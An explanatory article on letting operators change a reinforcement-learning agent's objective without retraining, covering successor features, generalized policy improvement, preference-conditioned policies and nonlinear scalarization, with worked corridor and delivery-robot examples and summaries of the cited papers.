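# Changing a trained agent's objective without retraining, with preference-conditioned policies and successor features

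## Why a trained policy is tied to its objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events. For example, a delivered parcel might earn +1 and a collision −10. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes and is usually a neural network. The designer usually fixes the reward before training starts, and the trained policy serves that one objective for as long as it runs.

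A warehouse operator may want the same robots to prioritise speed in December and low energy use in January. An ordinary policy can't switch objectives this way, but two families of methods let a person change the objective while the agent runs. One trains a single preference-conditioned policy, which receives the preference as an input and is trained on many settings of it. The other learns successor features, which are predictions of how much of each measured quantity, such as parcels or energy, a policy will accumulate. Putting new weights on those quantities then produces new behaviour immediately.

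### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy π maps states to actions, and its score from time t onwards is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

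G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine-tenths as much.

The action value is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[G_t | S_t = s, A_t = a]

An agent that knows these values can improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest value in every state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) restates the classic guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Under certain conditions, repeating evaluation and improvement leads to an optimal policy.

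The agent can do this without knowing the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a value for each state and action. After every step, it moves the value for the previous state and the action taken there towards R + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Errors in the stored values shrink as the agent gathers experience.

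### The two-item corridor

In a simple example, a corridor has four cells, numbered −1, 0, 1 and 2, with item A in cell −1 and item B in cell 2. A robot starts in cell 0 and can move left, move right or stay at each step. It collects an item by entering its cell, and the item then disappears. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward features, which are the quantities used to compute the reward, are the numbers of As and Bs the robot collects in a step. The state must include both the robot's position and which items remain, so there are twelve possible states.

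Suppose the designer trains the robot with each item worth 1. If it goes left first, it collects A on the first step, for 1, and reaches B on the fourth, for 0.9³ = 0.729, a return of 1.729. If it goes right first, B comes on the second step (0.9) and A on the fifth (0.9⁴ = 0.6561), a return of about 1.556. So the robot learns to go left. What happens when the worth of B changes after training? With A still worth 1, the returns are these:

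| Plan | B worth 1 | B worth 3 | B worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.729 | 3.187 | 0.271 |
| B, then A | 1.556 | 3.356 | −0.244 |
| A, then stay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A different policy is best in each column. The robot should fetch A and then B if B is worth between 0 and about 2.01, fetch B first if B is worth more than that, and leave B alone if B is worth less than 0.

The trained robot fetches A and then B in all three cases. Its policy maps states to actions, and the state does not include the reward for B, so changing that reward does not change what the robot does. The stored action values do not help either. The value of going left from the start is 1.729, the sum of 1 from A and 0.729 from B. It would also be 1.729 if A were worth 1.729 and B nothing, so that number alone is not enough to calculate what going left would earn if B were worth 3.

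In the DeepMind article *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a commuter who always stops for coffee. One route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee. If distance counts −1.5 per unit and coffee counts 1 per star, the route is worth −1.5 × 4 + 3 = −3. An ordinary value-learning agent keeps only this total. The café also has five-star food. On a morning when the commuter is hungry and food counts as much as coffee, the route is worth −3 + 5 = 2, but the agent can't work that out because it has no record of the food.

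### Retraining, planning or preparing

Continuing to train an agent under a new reward doesn't always change its behavior. In the corridor, suppose B rises to 3 and the fully trained robot continues Q-learning with a learning rate of 1. Each trip starts in cell 0 with both items in place, and the robot always takes the action with the highest stored value. The first trip corrects only the value of the last step, into cell 2. Each later trip carries the correction one step further back, and after the fourth, the stored value of going left from the start is correct at 3.187. The stored value of going right is still 1.556, learned under the old reward, because the robot has not gone right since the change. The correct value is 3.356, so going right is now better, but the robot will keep going left unless it sometimes explores at random.

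Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Predictive representations*, a review of the field. When the worth of a single state changes, every stored value that looks ahead to that state must also change, and each takes experience to correct. With twelve states this is a minor problem, but with a neural network and a rich environment it requires a lot of data. According to the DeepMind article, an agent typically needed data equivalent to several weeks of uninterrupted play for a single Atari game, while people in some cases reached the same level in fifteen minutes. A designer also cannot train one policy for every possible preference beforehand, because there are infinitely many possible weightings.

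A model-based agent avoids the relearning by planning. It keeps estimates of the transition probabilities and rewards, and computes its actions from them. When the reward at B goes from 1 to 3, the agent changes one entry in its reward model, recalculates, and turns right on the next trip. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that such an agent differs in kind, not just in speed, from a model-free agent, which stores values without a model. The planner can choose correctly at the start of a maze as soon as it learns of a change at the far end, while the model-free agent generally has to travel from the start to the far end first.

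Planning requires computation and a model of the environment. Value iteration, the textbook planning method, updates every state in repeated sweeps, and the number of operations per sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the corridor, that is only 3 × 12² = 432 operations, but a robot with a camera has so many possible states that the method is infeasible. Tree search looks ahead only from the present state and has done very well at Go and chess, where the rules provide an exact model. Carvalho and colleagues judged that model-based methods have had limited success in a wider range of problems, such as video games, because a good model is hard to learn and long plans are hard to compute.

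The remaining option is to prepare for many objectives during training, as both preference-conditioned policies and successor features do. The agent stores more than a single value per action but much less than a full model. In the corridor, it might keep separate predictions about A and B, or train with the worth of B as an extra input over a good range of values. When the worth of B changes, the agent needs only a little arithmetic in the first case, or one pass through a network in the second.

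Designers have to anticipate how the objective will vary. A robot that has tracked only As and Bs can't adapt when its operator wants to save the battery. These methods also assume that the environment stays the same while the objective changes. Russek and colleagues show this limit by simulating two kinds of maze experiment that go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In one, a reward appears in a maze that the animal already knows; in the other, a barrier closes the familiar path. An agent with stored predictions of where it will go can adapt to the new reward, but it fails with many changes of the second kind because its predictions are now false. A wall between cells 0 and 1 would cause the same problem for the corridor robot, whose stored forecast would still show it reaching B on the fourth step. A planner would revise one transition and stay with A.

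### Where the idea came from

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, which separates the states a policy visits from the rewards in those states. For a given policy and each pair of states, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding the results gives the policy's value from the starting state. Dayan wanted to improve generalization by having a learner treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. The same representation can also be used to evaluate a policy under new rewards, because changing the rewards doesn't change that policy's expected visits.

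Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the importance of several objectives as numeric weights that vary over time. They observed that a small number of optimal policies may cover the infinitely many weight settings well. In the corridor, for example, three plans are enough for every possible worth of B when A is worth 1. Their method stores a finite set of policies, picks a suitable one for the current weights and improves on it. They tested it on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the fable of a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. The method was tabular, with a separate entry for each state. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) later pointed out in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this was not feasible for problems that need neural networks or other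 function approximators.

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal as a second input to the value function, so that one network could generalize over goals as well as states. Their function V(s, g) gives the long-term reward from state s when the goal is g. A preference-conditioned policy takes preference weights as input instead of g. Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features in a 2016 paper, presented at a conference in 2017. They replaced Dayan's count of visits to each state with expected totals of chosen features, which made the idea usable in continuous spaces and allowed a network to learn the totals from data.

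### Hungry and thirsty animals

Barreto and colleagues motivate their set-up with the example of an animal that needs food more at some times and water more at others. Its map of its territory stays the same as its needs change, and only the weight it gives to what it finds there shifts. No animal can relearn its territory every time it gets thirsty, so brains must have some way to adapt without doing so.

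In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats to expect a squirt of disgustingly salty solution whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, and sugar water whenever another did. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected drugs that mimic the brain signals of salt deficiency, a condition these rats had never been in, and the next day presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored a third lever that predicted nothing. Some days later, with their sodium restored, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

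Ordinary value learning cannot produce this behaviour, as *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out. A stored value learned from disgust should have kept the rats away until they had tasted the salt again and found it good. A learner could observe its own hunger or salt need and learn from experience how to act in each condition, and animals may well do some of that. But these rats had no experience of the new condition to learn from.

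Researchers disagree about the explanation. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats used a kind of model, in which the lever evoked the outcome's saltiness and the brain revalued that outcome according to the body's current state. They also caution that the finding concerns a reflex-like, Pavlovian response, since approaching the lever gains the rat nothing. When an animal has learned actions to obtain an outcome, it may have to taste the outcome again in its new state before it adjusts those actions.

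Millidge and colleagues look for a mechanism that needs less computation than a model, because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs. They propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and adds these values together, weighted by current needs. The direct neural evidence so far is limited to a reanalysis of nineteen dopamine neurons from one monkey, which they call preliminary. If they are right, fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus reset the goals of a complicated learned system many times a day without retraining it, and an engineer could hope to build the same kind of control from outside. The salt experiment on its own supports only the weaker claim that some mechanism allows goals to be reset without retraining, and that mechanism may need a lot of computation.

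For any fixed policy, the weighted sum of the separate values equals the value of the weighted reward, because a sum of rewards can be split by type. Millidge and colleagues also say that this sum gives the optimal value function for any weighting, which does not follow. In the corridor, the best return is 1 with reward for A alone and 0.9 with reward for B alone. These add up to 1.9, but when both items count the robot can earn at most 1.729, because it cannot set off to the left and to the right at the same time.

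## Writing the objective as features and weights

Most methods in both families assume that the reward has a particular form. At each step the agent measures a vector of reward features, φ, and the operator supplies a vector of preference weights, w, with one number per feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

In the corridor, φ is (1, 0) when the robot collects A, (0, 1) when it collects B, and (0, 0) at every other step. Setting w to (1, 3) makes B worth three times as much as A.

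This form lets the return split by feature, because w is the same at every step and comes out of the discounted sum:

G = φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … = (φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …)·w

The bracket contains the discounted total of each feature. For a robot that fetches A and then B, these totals are (1, 0.729), whatever B is worth. A reward that depended on the square of a feature would not split this way, because a feature's total does not determine the total of its squares.

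### Rewards that nobody foresaw

In the 2016 paper on successor features, Barreto and colleagues call this assumption "not restrictive". They argue that φ can be anything, so a designer can make any reward they want one of the features and give it a weight of 1. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues repeat the point in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019).

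The argument is correct, but it only helps with rewards that the designer knows when choosing the features. Suppose the corridor robot has trained with features that count As and Bs, and the operator now wants to subtract 0.4 from its reward for every move to save the battery. A move into an empty cell has φ = (0, 0), so its reward is 0 whatever w is. The operator can express the new objective exactly by adding a third feature that counts moves and setting w to (1, 1, −0.4), but the robot would need more training to act on it.

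With the charge, fetching A and then B takes four moves, whose discounted total is 3.439, so it returns 1.729 − 0.4 × 3.439 ≈ 0.353. Fetching A and then staying put returns 0.6, the best available. The operator could get this behaviour from the old features by pretending that B is worth −1, but would first have to work out by hand that the robot should leave B alone.

If the number of states is finite, a designer can cover every reward in advance by giving each possible transition its own feature, which is 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. (With one feature per state instead, as Carvalho and colleagues note, successor features are the same as Dayan's successor representation.) The corridor would need 12 × 3 × 12 = 432 features. Barreto and colleagues point out that a designer can omit any transition whose reward is always zero, and only four transitions in the corridor ever yield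 an item. But the designer still has to know which transitions might matter, and a robot with a camera has far too many to list. A shorter list of features is easier to learn from but covers fewer objectives.

### Choosing features by hand

Designers often write the list of features themselves. In one of the 2016 experiments, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach target positions. The agent trained on four of the twelve targets and then did well on the other eight. The features were the negative distances to all twelve, so although the eight test tasks were new, the agent had measured its distance to each of those targets throughout training. The result is good evidence that an agent can handle new weights, but the experiment did not test objectives that the designer had left out of the features.

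A hand-written list can also leave out how events relate to each other. If the operator offers a bonus for fetching A before B, counts of As and Bs are not enough, and the designer would need another feature, such as "collected B when A was already gone". Grimm and colleagues exclude such tasks from their guarantee. Their method covers tidying toys into a box, but not cooking a meal, where the order of the steps matters.

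In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) argue that hand-made features cannot scale to real-world applications. They want the agent to learn its features from raw images.

### Learning features from rewards

When several tasks share the same features and differ only in their weights, the agent can learn the features by regression. It fits one function φ̃ shared by all the tasks and a weight vector w̃ᵢ for each task i, so that φ̃·w̃ᵢ is close to that task's reward. Barreto and colleagues tested this on a navigation problem with 250 successive tasks, using data from the first 20 to learn the features. The agent with learned features reached good performance sooner than one with the exact features. The researchers suggest that the learned features were active over most of the environment and so gave the agent a denser learning signal.

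The regression is harder while the agent is still learning its policies. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, found that doing both at once was unstable. Successor features are totals of features, so their learning targets change whenever the features change. The features in turn depend on the data the agent collects by acting on its successor features.

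Their solution is to use the rewards of the training tasks as the features. In the corridor, suppose one training task has the reward r₁ = A + B and another has r₂ = A − B, where A and B are the numbers of each item collected. A new task in which B is worth 3 has the reward A + 3B, which equals 2r₁ − r₂. In general, if the training tasks include as many linearly independent weightings as there are underlying features, their rewards can express every reward that those features can. The successor features are then ordinary action values, one for each training task, and the agent can learn them from the rewards it observes.

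Chua and colleagues go further and learn the features alongside the policy, even on a single task. They first show why the obvious way of doing so can fail. The standard loss compares the successor features ψ at one step with the features at the next step plus the discounted successor features from there:

L = ½‖φ(S′) + γψ(S′, a′) − ψ(S, A)‖²

A network that controls both φ and ψ can bring this loss to zero by making them constant. With γ = 0.9, it could output 0.1 for every feature and 1 for every total in all states, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The features would then no longer distinguish a delivered parcel from a collision. Training moved towards this solution in a simulated two-room environment, where the average cosine similarity between pairs of successor features approached 1, meaning nearly all of them pointed in the same direction. A designer can monitor this similarity during training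 to detect the failure.

Their remedy uses two losses that both involve the reward. One adjusts w, with φ held fixed, so that φ·w predicts the observed reward. The other adjusts φ and ψ so that ψ·w matches the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Constant features do not minimize these losses, because the rewards differ between states. The features are the output of the network's image encoder, scaled to length 1. The method matched or outperformed earlier ones in grid worlds, 3D mazes and simulated robots, all seen as pixels. Some of those earlier methods also train the network to reconstruct its input.

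Learned features have two drawbacks for someone who wants to change the objective later. First, they have no names, so an operator who can understand a weight on parcels or energy can't understand a weight on the 37th output of an image encoder. Someone has to fit the weights to examples of the desired reward instead. Second, features learned from rewards for parcels may contain no information about the battery, because training didn't require it. Some methods, including that of Grimm and colleagues, learn features before the agent sees any reward.

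### Rewards outside the span of the features

The span of the features is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. The 2018 paper gives a guarantee for rewards outside it. The guarantee applies to generalized policy improvement (GPI), in which the agent chooses the action whose value is highest under any of several stored policies. If the agent does this for a reward rᵢ, but the true reward is r, then

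‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

The left side is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy. The first term on the right is the largest difference between the true reward and rᵢ, which is normally the closest reward the features can express. The second term is the difference between rᵢ and the nearest reward rⱼ for which the agent has a stored policy, and ε is the error in the agent's stored values.

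The battery charge shows how loose the bound can be. Without a feature for moves, the closest expressible reward is off by 0.4. Suppose the robot has an exact stored policy for the reward A + B, which is also off by at most 0.4. The other two terms in the bound are then zero, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 20 × 0.4 = 8. The best possible return from the start is only 0.6, and the robot loses about 0.25 by fetching B as well. So the theorem shows that the possible loss shrinks as the features get closer to the true reward, but a designer could rarely use it to certify a particular policy.

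Barreto and colleagues also tested this in 2018, in a simulated 3D room with four types of object, which the agent saw as images. They chose training tasks whose rewards could express only objectives that treated the third and fourth types alike, then tested the agent on objectives that treated them differently. Performance fell in some cases, but the effect was generally not strong. The violation was mild, however, because the features still separated the other two types.

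Features that can express every reward may not be enough for an agent to do well on a new objective. If all the training tasks in that room had negative rewards for objects, their rewards would span the same objectives as before. But the best policy for every task would be to stand still, and an agent with only those policies stored would probably do badly when objects became valuable. The 2018 paper leaves open how to choose training tasks that produce a good range of behaviour.

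### Features of different sizes

Changing a feature's units doesn't change the objective as long as the weight changes to match. If the designer switches from watt-hours to joules, the feature grows by a factor of 3,600, and dividing the weight by 3,600 restores the same reward. The units do matter when a person reads the weights as shares of importance, or when training draws the weights from a fixed range.

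Suppose each item is worth 1, one move in the corridor uses 400 joules, and the feature counts joules. A penalty of 0.4 per move then requires a weight of −0.001. If training draws the weight uniformly between −1 and 0, staying put is the best plan in 399 of every 400 draws, because fetching A is worthwhile only if the penalty per move is less than 1. A preference-conditioned policy would be trained almost entirely on standing still. If the feature counts moves instead, the same range is useful, because the robot should fetch both items when the penalty per move is less than about 0.3, and only A when it is between 0.3 and 1.

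Comparing features by their discounted totals is better than comparing them by their values at a single step. With γ = 0.9, a feature that equals 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10, while an item that the robot collects once contributes at most 1.

For rewards inside the span, Barreto and colleagues give a bound on the loss that also depends on feature size. The bound is 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + ε), where φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector. φ_max is 400 in joules and about 1.4 in moves, so the same distance between the new weights and the nearest trained weights adds about 280 times as much to the bound in joules. That distance therefore means little until the designer has settled the scale.

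### Outcomes that no weighting selects

Well-chosen features do not help if the person's preference is not a weighted sum of them. For example, a delivery robot might serve a northern and a southern district and have three policies for a day's work. The north policy delivers 10 parcels to the north and none to the south, written (10, 0). The south policy delivers (0, 10). The even policy delivers only (4, 4), because the robot loses time travelling between the districts.

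Switching from any of these policies to another makes at least one district worse off. If they are the only choices, all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of achievable outcomes in which no objective can improve without loss on another. Suppose the north has weight w and the south has weight 1 − w. The north policy scores 10w, the south policy scores 10(1 − w), and the even policy always scores 4. The higher of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no linear weighting selects the even policy.

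The north and south policies form a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every linear weighting. An agent that trains only for linear weightings can ignore the even policy without scoring lower under any of them. The operator then can't get the even policy by changing the weights. A Pareto coverage set would include it, because it covers the whole front.

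A user who values the smaller of the two amounts would want the even policy, which scores 4, while the other two score 0. The choice of units also matters more for this utility than for a weighted sum, where an operator can undo a change of units by adjusting the weights. Taking the smaller amount makes sense only if both amounts are on a common scale.

### Utility of the average, or average utility

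A fourth option is for the robot to toss a coin each morning and follow either the north or the south policy all day. Its average delivery is (5, 5), although it never delivers (5, 5) on any single day. Is this better than the even policy for the user who values the smaller amount?

| | Average delivery | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Even policy | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

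The objective depends on whether the user applies the utility function u before or after averaging the returns. Applying u after averaging gives the utility of the average, u(E[G]), where G is the vector of returns. This criterion is called scalarized expected returns. Applying u before averaging gives the average utility, E[u(G)], called expected scalarized returns. The two are always equal when u is a weighted sum.

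If the parcels are spare parts that each district can store for months, the average matters and the coin toss is better. If they are hot meals, the coin toss leaves one district hungry every day, so the even policy is better.

Average utility is the harder criterion for these methods. Successor features are expected totals, and the coin toss has the same expected totals as a policy that reliably delivers (5, 5), so an agent that stores only those totals cannot distinguish the two. The best action may also depend on what has already happened that day. For example, a robot that has made four deliveries in the north should turn south, so its state has to include a running count of deliveries. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) note in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that this criterion causes problems with consistency over time as well as with optimization.

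Under the utility of the average, the coin toss beats the even policy in both districts, so the even policy drops off the Pareto front. More generally, when an environment has finitely many states and actions and policies may randomize, the achievable average returns form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents.

Linear weights still can't reliably select an outcome between the two ends of a flat side, such as (5, 5). At equal weights, the north policy, the south policy and every mixture of them all score 5. At a weight of 0.51 for the north, the only best outcome is (10, 0), and at 0.49 it is (0, 10). An operator who moves the weight slowly through the middle therefore sees the deliveries jump from one district to the other.

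### General rewards at each step

Researchers have relaxed the linear assumption both in the reward for a single step and in the utility of the whole return. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) relaxes it for the single-step reward R(φ), which can be any function of the features.

In one of their test environments, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda had agents collect objects that were orange or blue and were boxes or triangles. The features recorded colour and shape separately, and the general tasks gave each combination its own random reward. A weighted sum of these features can't represent arbitrary rewards for the four combinations. The rewards for an orange box and a blue triangle must have the same total as those for an orange triangle and a blue box, because each pair contains both colours and both shapes. For example, no weights can give a reward of 1 to each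 object in the first pair and 0 to each object in the second.

The method stores more than the total of each feature. For a given state and action, it learns how often each whole feature vector will occur, with later occurrences discounted:

ξ^π(s, a, φ) = Σₖ γᵏ p(φₜ₊ₖ = φ | s, a; π)

In ξ, expected visits to orange boxes, for example, are separate from expected visits to blue ones. To evaluate a policy under a new reward, the agent multiplies ξ by R(φ) for each feature vector and sums the results, or integrates if the features are continuous.

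When features are discrete, a designer could get the same result with a linear form by adding a feature for every combination, but n yes-or-no features have 2ⁿ combinations. A nonlinear form helps more when features are continuous. For example, if a robot should stay near a preferred speed, a linear weight on speed makes faster always better or always worse, so no weight makes the reward highest at the preferred speed.

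Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their learning rule converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions for Q-learning, including visiting every state and action infinitely often. Their transfer bound no longer has a term for the distance between the true reward and the linear span of the features. They also report better results than with ordinary successor features, even on tasks with linear rewards.

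However, the method does not help the user with two districts, who cares about the smaller of the two totals. If the robot delivers one parcel at a time, φ is (1, 0) or (0, 1) at each delivery, so the smaller number is always 0. No reward computed from a single step's features can express the smaller total.

### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization

Kubo and colleagues apply a nonlinear utility to the average return. They start from a "utopia point" I, which is at least as high as any achievable return on every objective. The weights ω are positive and add up to 1, and the utility of an average return f is

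u(f, ω) = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ)

As the smoothing parameter τ approaches 0, this becomes the negative of the largest weighted shortfall from the utopia point. The agent then does best by improving whichever objective has that shortfall.

For the delivery robot with I = (11, 11) and very little smoothing, the largest weighted shortfall at equal weights is 5.5 for the north or south policy, 3.5 for the even policy and 3 for the coin toss, so the best outcome is (5, 5). If the weight for the north rises to 0.6, the best outcome becomes (6.2, 3.8), which the robot can reach by choosing the north policy on 62% of days. A linear weighting of 0.6 would send every parcel north.

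Kubo and colleagues prove that this good behaviour is general under certain conditions, including that the environment has finitely many states and actions. If every weight is above zero, exactly one average return is optimal, and it lies on the Pareto front, although several policies may achieve it. Conversely, every point on the front is optimal for some positive weights. If every weight is also at least some fixed δ > 0, and the utopia point is strictly above every achievable return, the optimal return is Lipschitz continuous in the weights. This means it changes by at most a constant L times the change in the weights, so it never jumps.

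The proof gives a formula for L, but its value can be enormous. For the delivery robot with τ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 65 million, while the outcome near equal weights actually changes by about 16 parcels per unit of weight. An operator can use the theorem to rule out jumps in this setting, but not to predict how sensitive the robot will be to the weights.

The theorems also do not extend to neural networks, which Kubo and colleagues tested experimentally. On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, they ranked six methods by hypervolume, a measure of how much of the outcome space a method's policies cover. Their main method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weighting. On expected utility, the average ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping confidence intervals.

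All of this concerns the utility of the average. If the parcels are hot meals, the method still ranks the coin toss above the even policy, even though the coin toss leaves one district with nothing each day.

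## Reusing stored policies through successor features

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the discounted feature totals of one trip are enough to work out what the trip earns under any weights. To choose an action, an agent needs those totals before the trip, as predictions. The successor features of a policy π are these predictions. For each state s and action a, they give the discounted total of every feature that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and follows π from then on:

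ψ^π(s, a) = E^π[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | s, a]

Here φ₁ is the feature vector of the step that a produces, φ₂ is the vector of the step after it, and E^π averages over everything that can happen under π. The action value of π then follows in a few lines:

Q^π(s, a) = E^π[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, a]
= E^π[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … | s, a]
= E^π[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … | s, a]·w
= ψ^π(s, a)·w

This is the same split as for the return of a single trip, except that w also moves outside the average, since it does not depend on chance.

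### Learning the predictions

The successor features at one step depend on those at the next:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

This is a Bellman equation, the consistency condition that action values satisfy, with the feature vector in place of the reward. An agent can therefore learn ψ with the same methods it would use for action values. After each step, it moves its stored ψ(s, a) towards the features it just observed plus γ times its stored ψ for the next state and the action π would take there. The agent does not have to be following π, so the same experience can train the successor features of several policies.

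Suppose the corridor robot has two stored policies. Policy 1 walks to A and stops, and policy 2 walks to B and stops. From cell 0, with both items in place, their successor features are these, with the total for A first:

| First move | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | (1, 0.729) |
| Stay | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| Right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.9) |

The first move can be one that the policy itself would not make. Policy 2 would go right from cell 0, but the table also includes going left first and then following policy 2. The robot then picks up A on the way and reaches B on the fourth step. The Bellman equation gives the same result. From cell −1, with A gone, going right under policy 2 has successor features (0, 0.81), so going left from cell 0 has (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0.81) = (1, 0.729).

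Each column belongs to one policy. Changing the weights gives correct new values for that policy but does not change what it does. If only B counts, so that w = (0, 1), every first move has value 0 under policy 1 because that policy never fetches B. These values don't help the robot find B. Policy 2 is more useful. With w = (1, 1), policy 2 still goes right, which is worth 0.9, but its column shows that going left first is worth 1.729. How much the robot can gain from new weights therefore depends on which policies it has stored.

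### Generalized policy improvement

GPI evaluates all the stored policies π₁, …, πₙ under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w

Barreto and colleagues introduced this rule together with successor features. The agent applies the rule in every state. In the corridor, each choice takes six dot products, one for each combination of the two policies and three actions.

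With w = (1, 1), the best value for going left is 1.729, from policy 2, and the best value for either of the other moves is 0.9, so the robot goes left and collects A. In cell −1, the best value is 0.81, for going right under policy 2, so the robot walks to B. It earns 1.729, while policy 1 earns 1 and policy 2 earns 0.9. With w = (1, −1), going left is worth 1 under policy 1 and 0.271 under policy 2, so the robot again collects A. After that, moves that avoid B are worth 0 under policy 1 and walking to B has a negative value, so the robot avoids B and earns 1, the most possible.

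GPI does not always find the best behaviour. With w = (1, 3), the robot should fetch B and then A, for a return of 3.356. But policy 2 stops once it has B, so the stored value of going right is only 2.7. Going left is worth 1 + 3 × 0.729 = 3.187 under policy 2, so the robot goes left and earns that return. If it had gone right, it would have gone back for A under GPI after fetching B, but the stored values at the start do not include that later improvement. When A is worth 1, the robot makes this mistake whenever B is worth between about 2.01 and 5.85.

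### Never worse than the best stored policy

Barreto and colleagues prove two theorems about GPI. Theorem 1 compares it with the stored policies. Let Q^πᵢ be the true action values of policy πᵢ under the new reward, and suppose that the agent's estimate of each is within ε of the truth for every state and action. If π is the policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate, then for every state s and action a

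Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose first that the estimates are exact. If a robot makes one choice by GPI and then hands control to the stored policy that gave this choice its highest value, it earns exactly that value. No stored policy could have earned more from the same state, because the value is a maximum over all actions and all stored policies. If the robot makes two choices by GPI before handing over, the second is at least as good as what the stored policy would have done, so the total cannot fall. The same argument applies to each further choice. Because of discounting, what happens after the handover counts for less the later the handover comes, so a robot that always uses GPI also does at least as well as the best stored policy.

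If the estimates are off by up to ε, the agent may overrate one action by ε and underrate a better one by ε, so it can lose up to 2ε in a single decision. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 could reduce the agent's return by up to 1, as much as A is worth. Large weights also magnify errors in ψ. If the predicted total for B is off by 0.05, the value is off by 0.05 when B is worth 1 and by 0.5 when B is worth 10.

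### How far from the best possible

Theorem 2, the bound that depends on the size of the features, compares GPI with the optimal policy for the new weights w, whose action values are Q*. It requires that each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for some weights wⱼ. Then

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

As before, φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights used in training.

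The proof starts from two tasks whose rewards differ by at most δ at every step. The return of any fixed policy then differs between the tasks by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and so does the best achievable return. Moving from the old task to the new one can lower the return of the old task's optimal policy by up to δ/(1 − γ) and raise the best achievable return by up to the same amount, so that policy falls short of the new optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). For weights w and wⱼ, the rewards differ by φ·(w − wⱼ), which is at most φ_max × ‖w − wⱼ‖. Theorem 1 then shows that GPI does at least as well as πⱼ, apart from the error term.

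This argument uses only the nearest stored policy, so it leaves out any gain from combining policies. In the corridor, policies 1 and 2 are optimal for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights (1, 1) are a distance of 1 from both, so the bound on the loss is 20, but the robot loses nothing.

Barreto and colleagues suggest using the theorem to choose training weights, spreading them so densely that every possible w has a near neighbour. In the corridor, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a neighbour within 0.005. If each item can be worth anything from 0 to 1, a square grid of that density has about 20,000 points. Yet for every w in this range, one of just two policies is optimal, either fetching A and then B or fetching B and then A.

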